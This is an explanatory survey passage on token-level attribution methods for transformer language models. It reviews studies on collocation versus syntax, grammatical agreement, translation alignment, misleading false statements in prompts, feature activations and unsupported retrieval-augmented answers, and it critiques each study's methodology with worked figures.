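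The two approaches work well together when the decomposition is used to choose what to change. Kamath and colleagues used theirs to pick a few features and heads from a very large number, then changed only those. One can also make the same word replacement twice, once letting the attention weights change and once freezing them as they were for the original text. For the final "food", the logit changes by 1.6 in the free run and by 0 in the frozen run, so the whole effect passes through the attention weights. If replacing "good" with "excellent" leaves the attention weights unchanged, the logit changes by the same amount in both runs, and the effect passes through the values alone.

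## What have token decompositions shown about models?

A decomposition scores every context token without rerunning the model, so researchers can use it to look for patterns across large collections of text. They have studied which words support a prediction, how models follow grammar, what translation models draw on and how false statements mislead a model. Most results describe what tokens contributed, given the attention weights the model used. Only the work on false statements also reran the models on changed texts.

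### Which context words matter most?

Oh and Schuler studied OPT-125M, using the change in log probability as the score. For each predicted word in the CoNLL-2012 development set, they kept only the context word with the highest score, which left 162,882 word pairs. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the score from properties of the pair.

The regression started with three basic properties: the length of the context, the distance between the two words and the log probability of the predicted word. Oh and Schuler then added four more predictors, one at a time, always choosing the one that improved the fit most. Two of them measure collocation, the tendency of words to occur together, by pointwise mutual information:

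$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,w)=\log_2\frac{P(u,w)}{P(u)\,P(w)} .$$

If two words each make up one in 10,000 words and the pair makes up one in a million word pairs, they occur together 100 times as often as chance would predict, and their PMI is 6.6. One version of PMI counts pairs of adjacent words, and the other counts pairs of words in the same document. The remaining predictors are whether the words have a direct grammatical link (a syntactic dependency), like the one between a verb and its object, and whether they belong to phrases that refer to the same thing (coreference).

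| Predictor, in order of inclusion | Coefficient | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| PMI, adjacent words | 1.220 | 6,151 |
| PMI, same document | 1.286 | 3,195 |
| Syntactic dependency | 1.055 | 1,982 |
| Coreference | 0.123 | 26 |

Oh and Schuler conclude that language models rely mainly on collocations, such as "wedding" before "groom", and less on syntax and coreference.

The gains exaggerate the difference between collocation and syntax, because grammatically linked words often occur together and a predictor added early is credited with whatever it shares with later ones. In the final regression, the coefficient for a dependency is almost as large as that for either measure of collocation. The coefficient for coreference is much smaller, but it also depends on how common coreference is. For example, a property that adds a full bit to the score but applies to only 1% of the pairs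 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its coefficient would be 0.1.

The data also contain only the top-scoring word for each prediction, so the regression explains how high the top score was, but not why that word beat the others in the context. Oh and Schuler take the effect of distance (a coefficient of 1.126) as a sign that the model can use words from far back, and that such words contribute a lot when it does. But including only top-scoring words could by itself make scores rise with distance, because a nearby word can come first by default when no word contributes much, while a distant word may come first only when its score is unusually high.

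### Do the scores match syntax and coreference?

In a follow-up experiment, Oh and Schuler used the scores to predict the annotations. If a word had grammatical links to $n$ earlier words, they took the $n$ highest-scoring words in the sentence and counted how many were linked to it. For coreference, they checked whether the highest-scoring context word belonged to an earlier mention of the same thing. The baseline for grammatical links was a random choice, and the baseline for coreference was the most recent word of the same part of speech.

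| Relation | Precision of the scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | 82.55% | 36.02% |
| Parts of a compound | 80.44% | 39.56% |
| Verb and direct object | 70.43% | 22.01% |
| Verb and subject | 61.15% | 39.79% |
| Determiner and noun | 52.03% | 36.52% |
| All dependencies | 56.20% | 29.22% |
| Coreference, singular proper nouns | 61.21% | 23.19% |
| Coreference, singular common nouns | 43.39% | 12.55% |
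| Coreference, personal pronouns | 26.55% | 36.80% |
| All coreferent mentions | 38.21% | 28.65% |

Adjectives and compounds, the relations with the highest precision, also have the highest average PMI between adjacent words, at 4.36 and 4.97. Oh and Schuler suggest that what looks like knowledge of syntax may be collocation. They note that direct objects are an exception, with a precision of 70% but an average PMI of only 0.91.

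Repetition explains much of the coreference result. An earlier occurrence of a word contributes a lot to predicting it again, and about 69% of the singular proper nouns repeated the main word of an earlier mention, compared with 31% of the personal pronouns. For pronouns, the scores did worse than choosing the most recent pronoun.

The model may still use what a pronoun refers to. The score measures support for "she" against every other likely word, including nouns and verbs, and "Mary" may decide between "she" and "he" but have little effect on whether a pronoun comes next. "Mary" could also affect the choice through the attention weights, an effect that a frozen decomposition doesn't count.

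Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on larger models. OPT-125M is small by current standards, and a larger model might depend less on collocation. As Oh and Schuler warn, the results may also not carry over from English to languages with freer word order.

### Which words do models use to follow grammar?

Comparing a correct word with an incorrect one removes most of the ambiguity about pronouns. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* applied ALTI-Logit to such pairs to measure how much each input token contributes to the difference between the two words' logits. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. ALTI-Logit traces this preference to "report", the head of the subject, even though the plural noun "Impressionists" is closer to the verb.

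To test this on many sentences, the researchers used rules to mark the words that determine the correct answer, such as the subject's head noun for a verb. They then ranked all context tokens by score and took the reciprocal of the highest-ranked marked token's rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. The table gives the averages for GPT-2 small, along with the average distance from the marked words to the prediction.

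| What the model must choose | Distance in tokens | ALTI-Logit | Gradient norm | Removing each token | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "herself" or "himself" | 3.2 | 0.964 | 0.793 | 0.959 | 0.699 |
| Noun after "this" or "these" | 1 | 0.646 | 0.363 | 0.350 | 0.459 |
| Verb, with another noun in between | 3.9 | 0.949 | 0.617 | 0.557 | 0.488 |
| Verb, with a distant subject | 16.4 | 0.566 | 0.433 | 0.371 | 0.249 |
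| Indirect object (IOI) | 14.9 | 1.000 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.245 |
| Noun that can perform a passive verb | 3.3 | 0.499 | 0.751 | 0.492 | 0.381 |
| "ever" or a word such as "also" | 3.2 | 0.417 | 0.785 | 0.663 | 0.599 |

The model seems to use the antecedent when it chooses between "herself" and "himself". This doesn't contradict Oh and Schuler's result for pronouns, because the two experiments test different things. But the test sentences are very short, so even a random order scores 0.699.

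The results for verbs are more impressive, since many of the sentences have a noun that differs in number from the subject between the subject and the verb. On the shorter verb sentences, tracing contributions back to the input gave a score of 0.949, while a simpler version of the method that credits each position with whatever its state contributes scored 0.802. The simpler version did better on nouns directly after "this" or "these", scoring 0.737.

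The paper says its method aligns with the linguistic evidence "consistently" better than the gradient and removal baselines, but the last two rows contradict this. For words such as "ever", ALTI-Logit did worse than a random order. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, its score rose to 0.711, still below the gradient norm's 0.820.

A low number can mean that the method missed the right word or that the model used a different one. The rules mark the words a linguist would rely on, but a model may reach the same answer another way. High numbers are easier to interpret, because a faulty method would be unlikely to pick the linguist's word by chance from 15 tokens away. The IOI result also has independent support, because the correct name contributed most in the tenth and eleventh layers, through heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified by intervention.

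The researchers also compared correct and incorrect predictions of GPT-2 XL. The marked words contributed less when the model preferred the wrong word, which they take as evidence that these words are crucial. This result is partly expected, because the logit difference is negative when the model prefers the wrong word, so at least some contributions must be lower than in the correct cases. It would be more informative to know whether the marked words account for most of the drop in logit difference.

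The word chosen for comparison can change which token comes first. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Hong and colleagues report DePass scores toward two possible next words, "Paris" and "known". Subtracting one from the other gives the scores for the preference:

| Token | Toward "Paris" | Toward "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| "France" | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |

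"Capital" has the highest score for "Paris", but most of that score also supports "known". "France" contributes slightly more to the preference for "Paris".

### What do translation models draw on?

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* measured how much each token in the source sentence adds to a translation model's logit for a word in the translation, then compared the strongest links with human alignments for 508 German–English sentence pairs. For a small model trained only on this language pair, this method's error rate was 26.0%, compared with 48.6% for attention weights and 36.4% for a gradient method. For M2M, a larger multilingual model, it was 27.3%, compared with 96.4% for attention weights.

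These numbers are from each method's best layer. The links also start at source positions whose states already contain information from neighboring words, so this isn't a full decomposition by input token. The low error rates suggest that each position still mostly represents its own word.

Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, were more skeptical about what decompositions reveal. They used Oh and Schuler's tangent rule to split each state of the translation decoder into three vectors, one for the source sentence, one for the translation so far and one for the biases. They compared each vector with the full state by relative length and by the cosine of the angle between them. For comparison, they also split the states by the type of layer that produced each part.

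Mickus and Vázquez trained six models that translate into English. Three translated from Russian and differed only in their random starting values, called seeds. The other three translated from Slavic languages, Indo-European languages and a broader set of languages, respectively. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and tested it on 19,425 sentence pairs.

If the measurements reflect what a model has learned, they should change as its translations improve. Across pairs of saved versions, they often correlated well with BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality. But the correlation varied between seeds. In the split by layer type, the correlation for the cosine of the bias part ranged from 0.095 to 0.413 in absolute value. Correlations were often much lower for individual sentences than for whole test sets.

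Mickus and Vázquez compared how the measurements changed over training and found that the Russian–English models weren't reliably more similar to one another than to the rest, even though they differed only in their seed. For the three-way split, none of the six tests was significant (p-values from 0.222 to 0.503). With three seeds, only three of the fifteen pairs of models match, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some results for the split by layer type were significant.

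They conclude that the geometry is highly specific to each model and that results from one model may not generalize to others. This caution applies to Oh and Schuler's regressions, which used a single model.

The evidence is less informative about whether attribution works for a particular prediction. Mickus and Vázquez didn't separate individual tokens, and they used lengths and angles instead of projections on a word. An attribution can also be correct without correlating with translation quality, because a model can draw heavily on the source sentence and still translate it badly.

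The measurements were also nearly the same whether the model wrote its own translation or received the correct one, with rank correlations above 0.986. But these correlations compare averages over the whole test set at successive points in training. Both averages shift as the model learns, so they could correlate closely even if the model's states differed between the two cases for many sentences.

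### Where does a false statement enter?

Hong and colleagues' experiment on misleading prompts, discussed earlier as a test of DePass, also shows how false information spreads through a model. A typical CounterFact question asks for the mother tongue of the Korean actress Go Hyeon-jeong, and a statement added to the prompt says it is French. Such false statements reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 57.52% to 10.16%. The prompt tells the model to use the given information as well as its own knowledge, so some wrong answers may come from following instructions.

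To find the misleading tokens, Hong and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell truthful prompts from untruthful ones using the state at the last token. In the middle and later layers, the probes were often more than 90% accurate. The researchers then averaged the probes' outputs from layer 10 upward and flagged every token whose state was, by this average, more likely to be untruthful than truthful.

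TACS, the older method, masks the flagged tokens themselves. Hong and colleagues instead used DePass to trace the untruthful signal in the flagged states back to the input tokens. They averaged the contributions and masked as many top-scoring tokens as had been flagged. According to a table caption, they masked 30% of the misleading tokens, but the appendix describes only this matching rule, not a fixed percentage.

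The table covers the three models not shown earlier. The percentages in parentheses are the share of the lost accuracy that masking restored.

| Model and dataset | No added statement | False statement | TACS masking | DePass masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.52 | 10.16 | 25.68 (33%) | 43.13 (70%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CounterFact | 72.20 | 9.51 | 33.29 (38%) | 55.62 (74%) |
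| Qwen2-1.5B, CounterFact | 44.04 | 3.51 | 17.75 (35%) | 43.32 (98%) |
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 66.10 | 33.05 | 43.57 (32%) | 46.51 (41%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TruthfulQA | 89.96 | 65.61 | 74.54 (37%) | 76.87 (46%) |
| Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.24 | 46.14 | 60.10 (56%) | 51.90 (23%) |

On CounterFact, DePass restored at least about twice as much accuracy as TACS for five of the six models, and about 1.3 times as much for Qwen2-7B. This suggests that the states that look untruthful are often at different tokens from the ones where the false information entered.

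The TruthfulQA results support this less strongly, because TACS did better than DePass for both Qwen2 models. The smaller model reached only 51.90% with DePass, about what guessing would give.

The probes were also trained on separate examples from the same two datasets as the test questions. They may have learned to recognize how these prompts present false statements, so it is unclear whether the procedure would find a false claim in an ordinary article.

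### Which words activate a feature?

Hong and colleagues applied the same tracing to sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B. One feature in layer 31 responds to climate change and its impacts. In a text about climate change and urban planning, it was active at several words:

| Position | Feature's activation | Contribution from "climate" | Contribution from the word itself |
|---|---|---|---|
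| "climate" | 35.25 | 26.88 | 26.88 |
| "change" | 15.69 | 16.50 | 0.56 |
| "environmental" | 7.47 | 9.44 | −0.66 |

DePass attributes the feature's activation at "environmental" to "climate", 21 tokens earlier, although it looks like a response to the meaning of "environmental". People often label features by the words where they are active, and this example suggests that they can mistake inherited information for a response to the current word. Hong and colleagues chose it as one of three illustrations, and they didn't replace "climate" to test whether the feature would switch off.

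### Can attribution detect unsupported answers?

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies related methods to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. It studies cases where the model gives an answer that the documents don't support, using graphs of how tokens in the question, the documents and the answer influence one another. It builds these graphs from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate MLPs with a small number of active units, and a locally linear version of the resulting model. It then adds up the influences between units to get one number for each pair of tokens. The graphs describe this replacement model, so their reliability depends on how well it imitates the original.

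*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of each generated token among seven sources: the question, the retrieved documents, the answer so far, the current token, the MLPs, the initial embedding and the final normalization. It applies the unembedding before and after each step of the model and records the change in the token's probability. The changes add up to the final probability because each step starts where the previous one ended.

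Lu and colleagues divide an attention layer's change among the sources by splitting it between heads, then dividing each head's share according to its attention weights. This reintroduces the problem that a position's state may carry information from other positions. If a state in the answer contains a fact from the documents, the method attributes that state's contribution to the answer instead of the documents.

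One paper adds up attribution scores by part of speech and trains a classifier on the totals to detect unsupported answers. It reports state-of-the-art results on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The classifier is more likely to flag an answer when the documents contribute little to its nouns, as expected, or when the final normalization contributes a lot to its numbers.

The contribution of normalization is harder to interpret because the method applies softmax to unnormalized states at every earlier step. Suppose there are only two possible words, with logits of 0.4 and 0.2 before the final normalization, which multiplies both by ten. The first word's probability rises from 55% to 88%, and the method attributes the 33-point increase to normalization, although normalization only rescaled a preference that earlier layers had produced. The score may still help detect errors, since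 a classifier can use any quantity that differs between supported and unsupported answers, even if it doesn't accurately measure where the answer came from.
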